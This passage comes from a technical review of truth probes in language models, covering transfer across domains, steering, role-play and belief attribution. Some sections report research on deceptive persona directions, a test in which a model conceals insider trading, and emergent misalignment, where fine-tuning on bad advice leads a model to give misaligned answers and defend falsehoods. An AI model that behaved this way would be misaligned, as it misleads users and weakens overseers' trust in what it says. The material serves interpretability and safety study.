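cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Ying and colleagues weight this by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain, which records how much the activations vary along each direction:

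cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The similarity between two probes' directions, weighted by the covariance of the test activations, equals the correlation between the probes' scores. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated components, with variances of 99 and 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. Their weighted similarity is (99 − 1) / 100 = 0.98, because the component on which they disagree hardly varies. Activations in the 70-billion-parameter model were also lopsided, varying along fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so two probes could differ in thousands of components and still give statements similar scores.

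The weighted similarity accounted for 98 percent of the variation in transfer between domains (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine. This makes sense, since a probe trained on the test domain separates its true and false cases well, and any probe whose scores closely match will too. But computing the similarity requires labelled examples from the test domain to train that probe. The measure can therefore explain why a probe failed on sycophancy, but it can't be used to predict whether the probe will work on free will.

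### Separating general from specific directions

To isolate directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues used repeated projection. They trained a probe on all the domains at once, scaled its direction θ to length 1, and removed that direction from every activation:

h_new = h − (θ · h) θ

If θ is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 0), then θ · h = 3 and the new activation is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along θ. The next probe must therefore use a different direction. The researchers first removed five directions shared by all the domains, then removed others shared by groups of domains, and finally trained probes on each domain separately.

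The first shared direction was accurate in every domain, from 85 percent on logical claims to 100 percent on a test in which a model conceals insider trading. The directions from the last stage were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere, partly because the earlier steps had already removed everything shared. Still, the results show that the activations contain both shared and domain-specific information.

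A second experiment found directions between these extremes. The researchers erased everything a linear probe could use to recognize one type of truth, then trained new probes on the other types. These probes still worked perfectly on their own type but now transferred to only some of the others. The researchers estimated that most of the shared information lay in directions common to three to six domains, rather than in one common to all.

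### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues then tested whether a model uses these directions. They gave Llama 8B 1,024 short factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a direction to the activations at a middle layer. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

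These changes are small. If the model originally gave the correct answer ten times the probability of the wrong one, a typical specific direction would raise the ratio to about 10.5, and the general direction would lower it to about 9.3. The effects were largest, at about 0.1 either way, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and smallest where it favoured the wrong one. The specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely but increased the wrong one's probability more.

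Ying and colleagues call the effects modest because steering adjusted the model's confidence but didn't reliably change its answers. They also think the general direction did badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. A direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The test also favoured the specific directions, because many of them came from collections of facts that resemble the test questions. Steering with a direction learned from facts about chemical elements might do nothing for a question about logic or ethics.

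### Universal across models, layers and prompts

*Truth is Universal*, by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, sounds like a claim that one direction serves every domain. In slides on the paper, however, "universal" means that the same structure appears in several language models. That structure has two dimensions. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. In simplified form, truth then shifts the activations by

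t × g + t × p × s

where g is a general truth direction and s is a direction whose meaning reverses when the statement contains "not". True and false statements differ along g + s if they are plain and along g − s if they are negated. A probe trained on plain statements learns g + s, so its ability to separate negated ones depends on

(g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

If s is longer than g, the probe gets negated statements backwards. If the two are equally long, it can only guess.

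Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the relative strength of the two directions changes across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation and the general one for about 10 percent, and probes trained on plain statements got nearly every negation backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions were about equal. In later layers the general direction dominated, and the same kind of probe worked on negations. The two-dimensional structure therefore looks like a stage in the model's processing. This favors uniformity, because a researcher who reads a late enough layer can use one rule for plain and negated statements.

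A probe trained on sums with one operation scored 0.96 on statements about cities, a very different subject. Other changes caused more trouble. A probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of presenting the statement alone, also changed the directions and made some probes fail. A method that is uniform across subjects may still need adjusting for the difficulty of the claim and the wording of the prompt.

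### Orthogonal across tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, came to the opposite conclusion, that models have many geometries of truth, each tied to a type of task. They tested probes on seven sets of questions. The probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions but did poorly between these and biology or mathematics. A probe trained on six sets didn't work well on the seventh, and neither did a more complex probe or the best weighted sum of the six separate probes.

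Part of their evidence is that most pairs of probes had ordinary cosine similarities below 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower values, with no pair of tasks above 0.31 in any of five models. Such figures are hard to interpret because Ying and colleagues' results show that two probes can be nearly at right angles and still agree. But the failures of transfer that Azizian and colleagues measured don't depend on how the angle between probes is calculated.

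A more important difference is in the labels. Azizian and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether the model's own answer was correct, while Bürger and colleagues labelled statements they had given the model. If a model believed its own wrong answer, a probe that read its beliefs would rate the answer as true, and Azizian and colleagues would count that as an error. To do well on their test, a probe has to detect the model's mistakes, and the signs of a mistake could easily differ between arithmetic and biology. Their results are therefore weaker evidence against a uniform representation of belief than against a uniform detector of correct answers, where the evidence is strong.

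Training on diverse data helps probes transfer in some cases. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA failed on eight other datasets. When Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on more than 40 datasets, transfer improved substantially. Azizian and colleagues had only six datasets to train on, so too little variety may partly explain their failure.

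### How post-training changes the directions

Ying and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. They found that post-training moved the directions for sycophancy further from those for the five types of truth, and that probes transferred less well between them. The researchers suggest that this may help to explain why chat models are more sycophantic, although the comparison doesn't show that the change in geometry causes the behaviour. In the Qwen models, this change appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly.

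*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training mostly preserves the representation of truth. A direction from a base model changed the post-trained model's "true" and "false" answers about as well as a direction from the post-trained model itself. This is compatible with the change that Ying and colleagues found, because that change concerned sycophancy and this experiment used plain statements. A probe trained on a base model might therefore still work on plain statements after post-training, but do worse when the assistant defers to a user.

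### Directions built from characters

Mahadik and Skapars also looked for something general, but started from characters instead of statements. They had two small Llama models play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each role, found the three directions along which the roles varied most, and trained probes on activations projected onto those directions instead of on the full activations. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones. Datasets on sycophancy still fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such groups reflect distinct states in the model or how they built the directions.

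In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on four larger models. They added roles that deny knowing things they know, along with honest counterparts, and used the difference between the average deceptive and honest activations as the direction. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this direction had an average AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes tested on datasets they hadn't been trained on. It also did better on two of the other models, but worse on Qwen, where it scored 0.453 against 0.559.

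The next test used replies in which the Llama model said "I do not know the answer", sometimes honestly and sometimes not. The wording was identical, and the direction scored 0.721, which is within the range of chance because 2.5 percent of random directions scored at least 0.733. The direction mostly tracked how deceptive characters talk. A separate direction, which contrasted questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, scored 0.793 on the same replies. This second direction also worked on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma.

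Even a perfect persona direction would measure whether the speaker is being honest, not whether the claim is true, so it should give a sincere mistake the same score as a sincere true statement. Persona directions could therefore be uniform across many kinds of lie without letting a researcher read what the model believes.

### The model or the method

As with Mendozza and Søgaard's probes, success on the training domains doesn't show whether a pooled probe has found one shared direction or added up several separate ones. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a large enough set of random features. Their experiments used vision models and simulations, but the mathematical result is general.

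Azizian and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that pooling datasets can work by adding separate directions together. They summed seven separately trained probes, and the result did about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets. The model therefore need not have a common truth direction to produce this result. Pooling doesn't always help, though. When Al Zami and colleagues combined ten families of role-play questions, the resulting direction scored 0.881, while the direction from the best single family scored 0.911.

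The transfer among Ying and colleagues' types of truth is harder to attribute to the method. The probe that scored 0.99 on empirical facts was trained only on definitions, so it could not have added a separate direction for empirical facts. The two domains must share something in the model's activations, either truth or a property that accompanies it. *Truth is Universal* has similar support, because its general direction worked on topics and types of statement absent from the training data. But Bürger accepted in an online discussion of the paper that this direction might be a combination of other features.

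The case for a common direction is much weaker once the pool includes sycophancy. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. Combining them would explain a weak effect. If ten domains had separate directions at right angles, an equal mix of the same length would push along each one only 1/√10, or about 32 percent, as hard. But that mix would still help, and the general direction made the model's answers worse. Some part of it must have done harm, most likely the sycophancy component.

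Herrmann and Levinstein allow sophisticated methods, so pooling data from several domains doesn't disqualify a probe, but the probe must also work on domains outside the pool. The evidence suggests that models have a partly shared truth direction that passes this test for plain statements, at least when the claims are easy. The direction that works for sycophantic lies seems to come from adding sycophancy to the training data. Researchers could pool only the five types of truth and repeat the steering experiment. If steering along the new general direction improved answers about facts, logic and ethics, the model would probably be using it.

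## When the model plays another character

If a user asks a chat model whether light needs a medium to travel through, it will answer no. If the user first tells it to play Charles Darwin in 1882, it is likely to answer that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, as physicists of the time believed. If the model has a single belief about light, at least one of these answers doesn't express it.

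Role-play is a good test of whether a persona's claims and a probe's readings measure the same thing. If the model changes its claims to suit the character but the reading stays the same, they measure different things. If the reading changes with the character too, the result is harder to interpret. The model's belief may change with the role, or the probe may track the beliefs of whoever is speaking. In the second case, it seemed to track the model's own beliefs only because the speaker was usually the truthful assistant.

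### Fifteen characters with outdated beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, another language model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as the one about the aether for Darwin, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. All the statements are false, so if role-play raises the probe's scores more for the accepted statements than for the rejected ones, the character's beliefs have affected the scores.

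The researchers used several methods to make the model play a character. The lightest was a prompt describing the character. In persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. In character training, which went further, they wrote a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted this description over its usual ones, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. When asked for its name, birthplace and occupation, the model answered as the character every time with the prompt and 98 percent of the time after persona fine-tuning.

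The probes came from Marks and Tegmark's plain true and false statements. Their raw scores would have been misleading, because the chat format and the role shift the scores of all statements. When a prompt told Llama to play a character, scores fell even for simple facts that people in any period would accept. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore placed each score on a scale set by the same model's scores for ordinary statements:

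calibrated score = (s − s_false) / (s_true − s_false)

Here s is the raw score, and s_false and s_true are the averages for ordinary false and true statements. If those averages are −3 and 3, a claim with a raw score of −1.5 gets 0.25. If training lowered every raw score by 2, the claim would still get 0.25.

They also tested how firmly the model held the claims. They started a conversation in which the model had already made one of the claims, then either replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." or asked a question whose answer depended on it. The table gives their main results for Llama, including results for a third kind of training, emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to broad misbehaviour.

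| Training | Movement towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning almost completely changed what the model said about itself but hardly changed the probe's readings. Falsehoods that the character would accept rose from about 0.38 to 0.43. They may have started that high because discarded theories sound more plausible than ordinary errors. Truths that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. When challenged, the model gave up most of the false claims, often while staying in character, but defended 65 percent of the truths. In shallow role-play, then, the character's claims differ from the probe's readings, and the model's behaviour under challenge agrees better with the probe.

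The agreement also holds weakly for individual claims. After persona fine-tuning, the model defended about 7 percent of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27 percent of those one standard deviation above it. Some of this difference could reflect how plausible each claim is, but the link remained when the researchers looked at how much training had changed a claim's score instead of the score itself.

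### How far did character training go?

The movements in the table are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The 0.05 is the rise in the accepted falsehoods. The 0.124, measured at layer 30, is how much more the accepted falsehoods rose than the rejected ones. The 0.28, measured at layer 56, is the rise in a different set of falsehoods, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

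The choice of layer matters because the probes were trained on plain text and then applied to chats. When Sturgeon and colleagues tested such probes on chat-formatted statements in Llama, the probes did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. At layer 56, the gap after character training was 0.201. The nearest equivalent for emergent misalignment is 0.27, which is the rise in falsehoods about atrocities minus the rise in ordinary factual errors. Character training therefore came closer to emergent misalignment than it appears to in the table.

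The size of the gap also depends on the probe. Character training changed Llama's truth direction much more than persona fine-tuning did. The average cosine similarity between the old and new probes was only 0.40 after character training, compared with 0.82 after persona fine-tuning. The gap was 0.201 with probes retrained on the new models, 0.04 with the original model's probe and scale, and 0.39 with the original direction but a scale recalculated for each new model. All three figures are positive, but the largest is almost ten times the smallest, so they are much better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

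Other evidence also suggests that character training changed more than how the model spoke. It lowered Llama's readings for modern truths that the character's contemporaries would have rejected, and after this training the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. Prompts and persona fine-tuning did not significantly lower these readings. On Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model, the movements came in the same order as in the table, at 0.04, 0.089 and 0.15.

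### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Sturgeon and colleagues produced the effect in Llama by training it on bad medical advice. After the training, 6 percent of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before.

Its truth readings also moved on subjects far from medicine. They rose by 0.29 for statements denying historical atrocities, 0.27 for statements praising the perpetrators and 0.16 for conspiracy theories, but by only 0.01 for ordinary factual errors. The training had rotated the truth direction, so the researchers repeated the measurement with the original model's probe and scale. The two largest rises grew to 0.48 and 0.56, so retraining the probe didn't create the effect.

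The amount of training alone also doesn't seem to explain the effect. When the researchers trained Llama on about 7,000 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, with the same settings as for the medical advice, the falsehoods she would have believed rose by 0.17. In the same comparison, the falsehoods about atrocities rose by 0.44 after training on the same amount of bad advice. The two sets of falsehoods again differ, but the model trained as Lovelace also defended only 3 percent of its claims, compared with 46 percent for the misaligned model.

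The behavioural results for emergent misalignment are weaker evidence of belief than the table suggests. The 56 and 82 percent are averages over thirteen categories of false statement, and the rates were high in all of them. One category consisted of plain errors, such as that Paris is the capital of Germany, for which the probe readings had barely changed. The model also did not defend claims significantly more often in the categories where the readings had risen most. Training seems to have made the model more likely to defend whatever it had already said, although it did defend its falsehoods more often than ordinary truths. Its behaviour alone would suggest that it had acquired false beliefs in all thirteen categories, but the probe readings suggest a narrower change.

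One explanation is that training on bad advice selected a new default character, as the persona selection model would predict, and that the probe reads this character's beliefs. But if the probe always read the character's beliefs, its readings should also have shifted when the model played Darwin, and they barely did. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest instead that persona fine-tuning steers the model toward a character it can already play, without changing its picture of the facts. Training on harmful advice may change how the model connects harm, authority and truth more generally. The truth direction did turn after this training, which fits the idea but doesn't establish it, especially since character training turned the direction even further.

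### Conversations that invert the readings

A conversation can have a much larger effect on a probe than a historical role did. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested Gemma 3 27B on yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They put each question to the model after a conversation, added first "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer, and recorded the activations at that word. They then compared a probe's scores for the two answers:

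margin = Σ (score of right answer − score of wrong answer)

The sum covers all the questions. If the right answer to one question scores 2 and the wrong answer −3, that question adds 5 to the margin. A conversation that lowered both scores by the same amount wouldn't change the margin. A negative margin means the probe generally rates wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

Their first test showed that such a probe can mislead. They told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer, and they gave it two examples. The model complied. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 99 to 12 percent, and the margin became negative. The model probably still represented basic science correctly, but the probe had probably learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

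To correct this, they trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling answers by the facts in both cases. A probe that detected the expected answer would get the opposite-day questions wrong, so training pushes the new probe towards detecting something that doesn't depend on the instruction.

Even the new probe's readings inverted during some conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras, supposed centres of energy in the body, and ended by calling itself a god. By the end of each conversation, the probe rated wrong answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than right ones, while its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. During the chakras conversation, its accuracy fell from 78 percent to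 zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 percent on general questions.

The chakras conversation is the clearer case. The researchers also asked the model whether it has subjective experiences and counted "no" as the factual answer, but that question is more open than whether chakras have healing powers.

Several more results suggest that the readings depend on the role the model is playing. The researchers had originally replayed conversations Gemma hadn't written as if it had, but a live conversation about consciousness had a similar effect. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side being argued. When the researchers extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticizes its earlier replies, the readings moved partway back.

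Stories changed the probe's readings much less than the conversations did. The readings hardly changed after the model had apparently written a story about a civilization inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that shared its name becoming conscious. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes come from the model playing a part, not from a deeper change in what it believes. If so, their probe doesn't measure what the model believes independently of its role, even after the opposite-day correction.

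### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in almost every detail that could affect a probe.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mainly Llama 3.3 70B | Mainly Gemma 3 27B |
| Source of the role | A prompt, examples or fine-tuning | A conversation of several turns |
| Place of the claim | A statement in the user's turn | An answer in the model's turn |
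| Token | The last one in the statement | "Yes" or "No" |
| Claims | Outdated beliefs on many subjects | The topic of the conversation |
| Scale | Distance between ordinary false and true statements | Right answer minus wrong answer |

The character hears a statement in the user's turn rather than saying it. Von Klinski and colleagues object that this leaves it unclear whether the model would have made the claim itself. But the placement of the statements probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Sturgeon and colleagues also put them in the model's turn and found no significant change in their results.

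The choice of token to probe could matter more. Von Klinski and colleagues had models play fifteen characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They tested whether probes could distinguish these characters' answers from the assistant's true ones. On Llama, a probe trained on plain statements scored 0.63 on the last token of the text and 0.90 on the marker that ends the model's turn. The activations at a "Yes" or "No" may also reflect whether the answer fits the role.

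The scales respond differently to the same change. Suppose role-play lowers a true claim's score from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises the corresponding false claim's score from 0.1 to 0.15. The false claim's score rises by only 0.05, but the margin between the two falls from 0.8 to 0.35. A small rise on Sturgeon and colleagues' scale could therefore accompany a large loss of separation. An inversion, with false claims scoring above true ones, is unlikely, though, because the researchers also checked truths that the characters would have rejected, and shallow role-play didn't lower the scores of these significantly more than those of other truths.

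The choice of claims is a more promising explanation. By its end, the chakras conversation contained many assertions about chakras, and the researchers tested related claims. A prompt that tells the model to be Darwin needn't mention the aether. Lampinen and colleagues' results support this explanation. If they had tested only general science claims, they would have concluded that the conversation left the model's factual representations mostly intact.

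*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways an earlier assertion Q could affect a model's credence in a later claim H. The model could take Q as true because the text asserts it, and hold the credence P(H | Q). Or it could average P(H | Q) and P(H | not Q), weighted by its own credence in Q. Yamin and colleagues used the same rule to check medical probabilities.

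Suppose Q is that energy flows through chakras and H is that a blocked chakra can cause illness. Let P(H | Q) be 0.9 and P(H | not Q) be 0.01, and suppose the model gives Q a credence of 0.02. If the model relies on its own credence in Q, its credence in H is about 0.03. If it accepts the assertion of Q, its credence in H is 0.9. A probe could therefore invert because the model infers what follows from the conversation, even though it would still reject Q if it considered Q separately.

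Schouten and colleagues tested probes on four smaller models, using pairs of sentences such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet." The probes generally responded to relevant premises, as they should, but they often responded to irrelevant ones too. In another test, they moved a premise's activations along the probe's direction and checked the probe's reading for the second sentence. The results suggest that models use this direction, among others, when they draw conclusions from a text. If that also holds in a long conversation, a model that has come to treat a false claim as true could start to treat related claims as true too.

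Von Klinski and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they also tested Gemma 3 27B. They trained their best probe partly on questions where the prompt called for the wrong answer, much like opposite day. They made the test harder by putting the assistant's true answers and the character's false ones under the same prompt, which instructed the model to be the character. The probe still scored 0.90 on Gemma 3 and 0.976 on Llama, so neither the choice of model nor training on reversed answers explains the inversion. The main remaining possible explanations are the length of the conversation, the claims the model had already made in it and the token where the probe is applied.

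Running this probe through the chakras conversation would be a direct test. If its readings didn't invert, something about the "Yes" and "No" tokens or the probe used there would probably explain the earlier inversion. If they did, long conversations would have an effect that short prompts lack. For now, the evidence supports treating a character's claims and a probe's readings as different candidates for the model's beliefs when the role is shallow. It doesn't show that any probe's readings stay the same however long the model plays a character.

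Fiction complicates this slightly. On Gemma 3, von Klinski and colleagues' probe did worst when the model played a British wizard from the world of Harry Potter, scoring 0.69 in the harder test. They suggest that the model's information about such detailed worlds is entangled with its information about the real one. Lampinen and colleagues found that stories had little effect, but in their tests the model told a story about other beings instead of speaking as a character in it.

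### Whose belief does a probe read?

Schouten and colleagues worry that a probe may detect what somebody mentioned in the text would believe. To test for this, Von Klinski and colleagues told the model in a prompt that it was playing Nora, a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and that its reply could agree or disagree with her view. They then compared a probe's scores for the answers 42 and 13. The probe should score 42 higher if it tracks the truth, or 13 higher if it tracks Nora's belief.

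A probe trained on plain true and false statements scored 0.62 on Llama, 0.91 on Gemma 3 and 0.001 on Gemma 4, with the same training data and procedure each time. On Gemma 4, it nearly always ranked Nora's answer above the correct one. The same method can therefore produce a probe that roughly tracks the truth in one model and the character's opinion in another. The probe trained partly on demands for wrong answers scored at least 0.999 on all three models, although its training data included no characters with private beliefs.

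We should expect a model to represent characters' beliefs, because it can't predict what people in a story will say or do without them. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested this with short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. If she doesn't, she still believes the false statement "The pitcher contains oat milk." The researchers trained one set of probes to classify whether such a statement was true in the story and another to classify whether the main character believed it.

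In Mistral-7B, probes on many attention heads could predict what was true in the story. Probes on most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 percent accurate. The model also seemed to use this information. On stories in which the character had a false belief, the model answered 33 percent of questions about that belief correctly without steering. Steering along a direction for "true to the character, false in reality" raised this to 66 percent, while steering along a random direction left it at 33. Steering also lowered accuracy from 95 to 85 percent on stories where the character's belief was true, so part of the effect may have been that the model became more likely to attribute mistaken beliefs to characters in general.

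*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that models represent the all-knowing reader's view fairly stably, while their representations of characters' beliefs vary with changes in the prompt that shouldn't matter. A probe that had picked up a character's belief might therefore look less stable than one that had picked up the truth, even if both worked well on plain statements. The survey also reports that representations of characters' beliefs become more reliable in larger and instruction-tuned models.

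In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and then asked about Anna's belief or about the cup. By copying small parts of the activations from one prompt into another, they found two components. One holds a colour, and the other, at the end of the question, selects whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one. This arrangement differs from storing beliefs in separate lists, one for reality and one for each character.

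The component that holds the colour doesn't determine whether it is the real colour or the one Anna believes is real. The researchers found this component by looking for the part of the activations that controlled answers about Anna's belief, but changing it also affected answers about reality, roughly 90 percent as strongly. Copying the selecting component from a question about belief into a second prompt made the model answer according to Anna's belief in the second prompt, without carrying over the colour from the first. When the researchers removed the selecting component from one model, correct answers about belief fell from 96 percent to zero.

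A probe on the activations at the colour word could classify perfectly whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But the part of those activations that controlled the answer barely used this distinction.

If reality is one of several perspectives that a model can select, a truth probe may read whichever perspective is currently selected. This could explain why stories affected Gemma less than conversations did. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that the same kind of component selected the perspective for beliefs, films, paintings and the past. A story comes with a label that lets the model keep the story's claims separate from reality. The chakras conversation has no such label, so the model might take its claims to be about the real world. This is speculative, because the paper's experiments used short sentences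 about coloured objects and involved neither role-play nor truth probes.

Researchers could separate the possibilities by having characters lie. Suppose the model plays a medieval physician who believes that bleeding cures fevers but tells a rival that it doesn't. In a second conversation, it plays a physician who doubts the cure but tells a patient that it works. The researchers then read the probe's score for "Bleeding cures fevers" after each conversation.

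| What the probe reads | Believer who denies the cure | Doubter who recommends the cure |
|---|---|---|
| The truth as the assistant would state it | False | False |
| The speaker's belief | True | False |
| What the speaker has asserted | False | True |

In most role-play experiments, including the chakras conversation, the character says what it believes, so the last two rows predict the same reading. Their predictions would differ if the character lied. The researcher would also need to vary the length of the conversation, since a probe's readings might match the first row after one exchange and another row after twenty.

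## Where the standards pull against each other

Herrmann and Levinstein hold that the better a candidate meets the four standards, the more sense it makes to call it a belief. This lets us compare two candidates when one does at least as well as the other on every standard. But Herrmann and Levinstein don't propose a rule for cases where one candidate is more accurate and the other has more effect on the output.

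### Accuracy and coherence

Suppose one candidate gives a true claim a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.2, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The first pair sums to 1.1, so it is incoherent, but its total Brier score is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The coherent pair scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which is much worse.

Subtracting 0.05 from each credence repairs the incoherent pair. The new credences, 0.85 and 0.15, score 0.045 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, they score 1.445, compared with 1.45 for the original pair. In general, if credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each lowers the score by e²/2, whether the claim is true or false.

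A theorem extends this to any finite list of claims. Bruno de Finetti worked it out for the Brier score, and Joyce later built an argument for the rules of probability on a result of the same kind. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for every continuous scoring rule that gives people the best expected score only when they report their actual credences. Under any such rule:

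- For every incoherent list of credences, some coherent list has a better total score however the facts turn out.
- For a coherent list, no other list does at least as well however the facts turn out.

The proof for the Brier score is geometric. The credences in a claim and its negation give a point on a graph. The facts are at (1, 0) if the claim is true and (0, 1) if it is false, and the coherent pairs are the points on the line between them. The Brier score is the squared distance from the credences to the facts. Moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it brings the credences closer to both ends, so the score improves whether the claim is true or false.

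Accuracy and coherence don't conflict in principle for credences, because anyone free to revise an incoherent list can improve it on both standards. They conflict when a researcher has to choose between candidates without revising them. A revised credence is also the researcher's construction, and the model may not use it. If the revision lowers a credence from 0.9 to 0.85, but the model accepts a bet that is worthwhile only above 0.88, its choice fits the original credence and not the revised one.

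The theorem also doesn't show which credence is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes an example by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has a credence of 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. The nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, which changes the credence in heads even though it matched the evidence. So does every pair guaranteed to beat the original on the Brier score. The sensible correction is to lower the credence in tails to 0.3, but that would score worse than the original if the coin landed tails.

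The best repair depends on the scoring rule. If the original probabilities are 0.9 for a claim and 0.2 for its negation, the best repair under a logarithmic score is about 0.857 and 0.143. Under the Brier score, that pair scores worse than the original if the claim is false.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found that making a model's forecasts of real events more consistent did not make them more accurate, although models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores. Its program asked a model related questions and adjusted the forecasts to fit together. The forecasts became more consistent on the kinds of check the program had optimized for, but not on other kinds. The theorem allows accuracy to stay the same because it guarantees a better total score, not a better score on each claim. When the forecast for the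 true claim moves from 0.9 to 0.85, its score worsens from 0.01 to 0.0225, and the total improves because the negation's score improves by more.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured accuracy and coherence separately in seven frontier models. In one task, a model read news sources' track records and estimated the probability of an event. In separate calls, it estimated how likely a source was to be careful, and how likely the event was if the source was careful and if it was not. As in Yamin and colleagues' diabetes test, these answers imply a second estimate of the event's probability, and the gap between the two estimates measures incoherence. Potash expressed gaps and errors in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 0.5.

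Claude Haiku 5.5 had a larger average gap between its direct and implied estimates than Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.37 against 0.26), but a smaller average error (0.50 against 0.73). This is only weak evidence that coherence and accuracy conflict, because the difference in coherence was not statistically significant and GPT-6.1 Sol did best on both measures. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, partly because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A gap is therefore a useful sign of error, but it doesn't supply the right answer, since the implied estimate was closer to the truth than the direct one on only 39 to 49 percent of questions, depending on the model.

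For plain beliefs, which have no degrees, accuracy and consistency can conflict in principle. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, a candidate that believes of each ticket that it will lose is inconsistent, but right 99 times out of 100. If a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 2, it always scores 97. To be consistent, it would have to suspend judgment on at least one ticket. Suspending judgment on one would earn 99 points if that ticket won and 96 otherwise, or about 96 on average. Herrmann and Levinstein's request for only rough coherence therefore has a justification besides the imperfection of models, since strict consistency among plain beliefs can reduce accuracy.

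### Accuracy and use

A candidate can be accurate even if the model makes little use of it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a series of directions in three models. The series ran from a direction designed to separate true from false answers as well as possible to the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. They compared the directions at steering strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but steering along them changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as steering along the difference between averages, which was a considerably worse probe.

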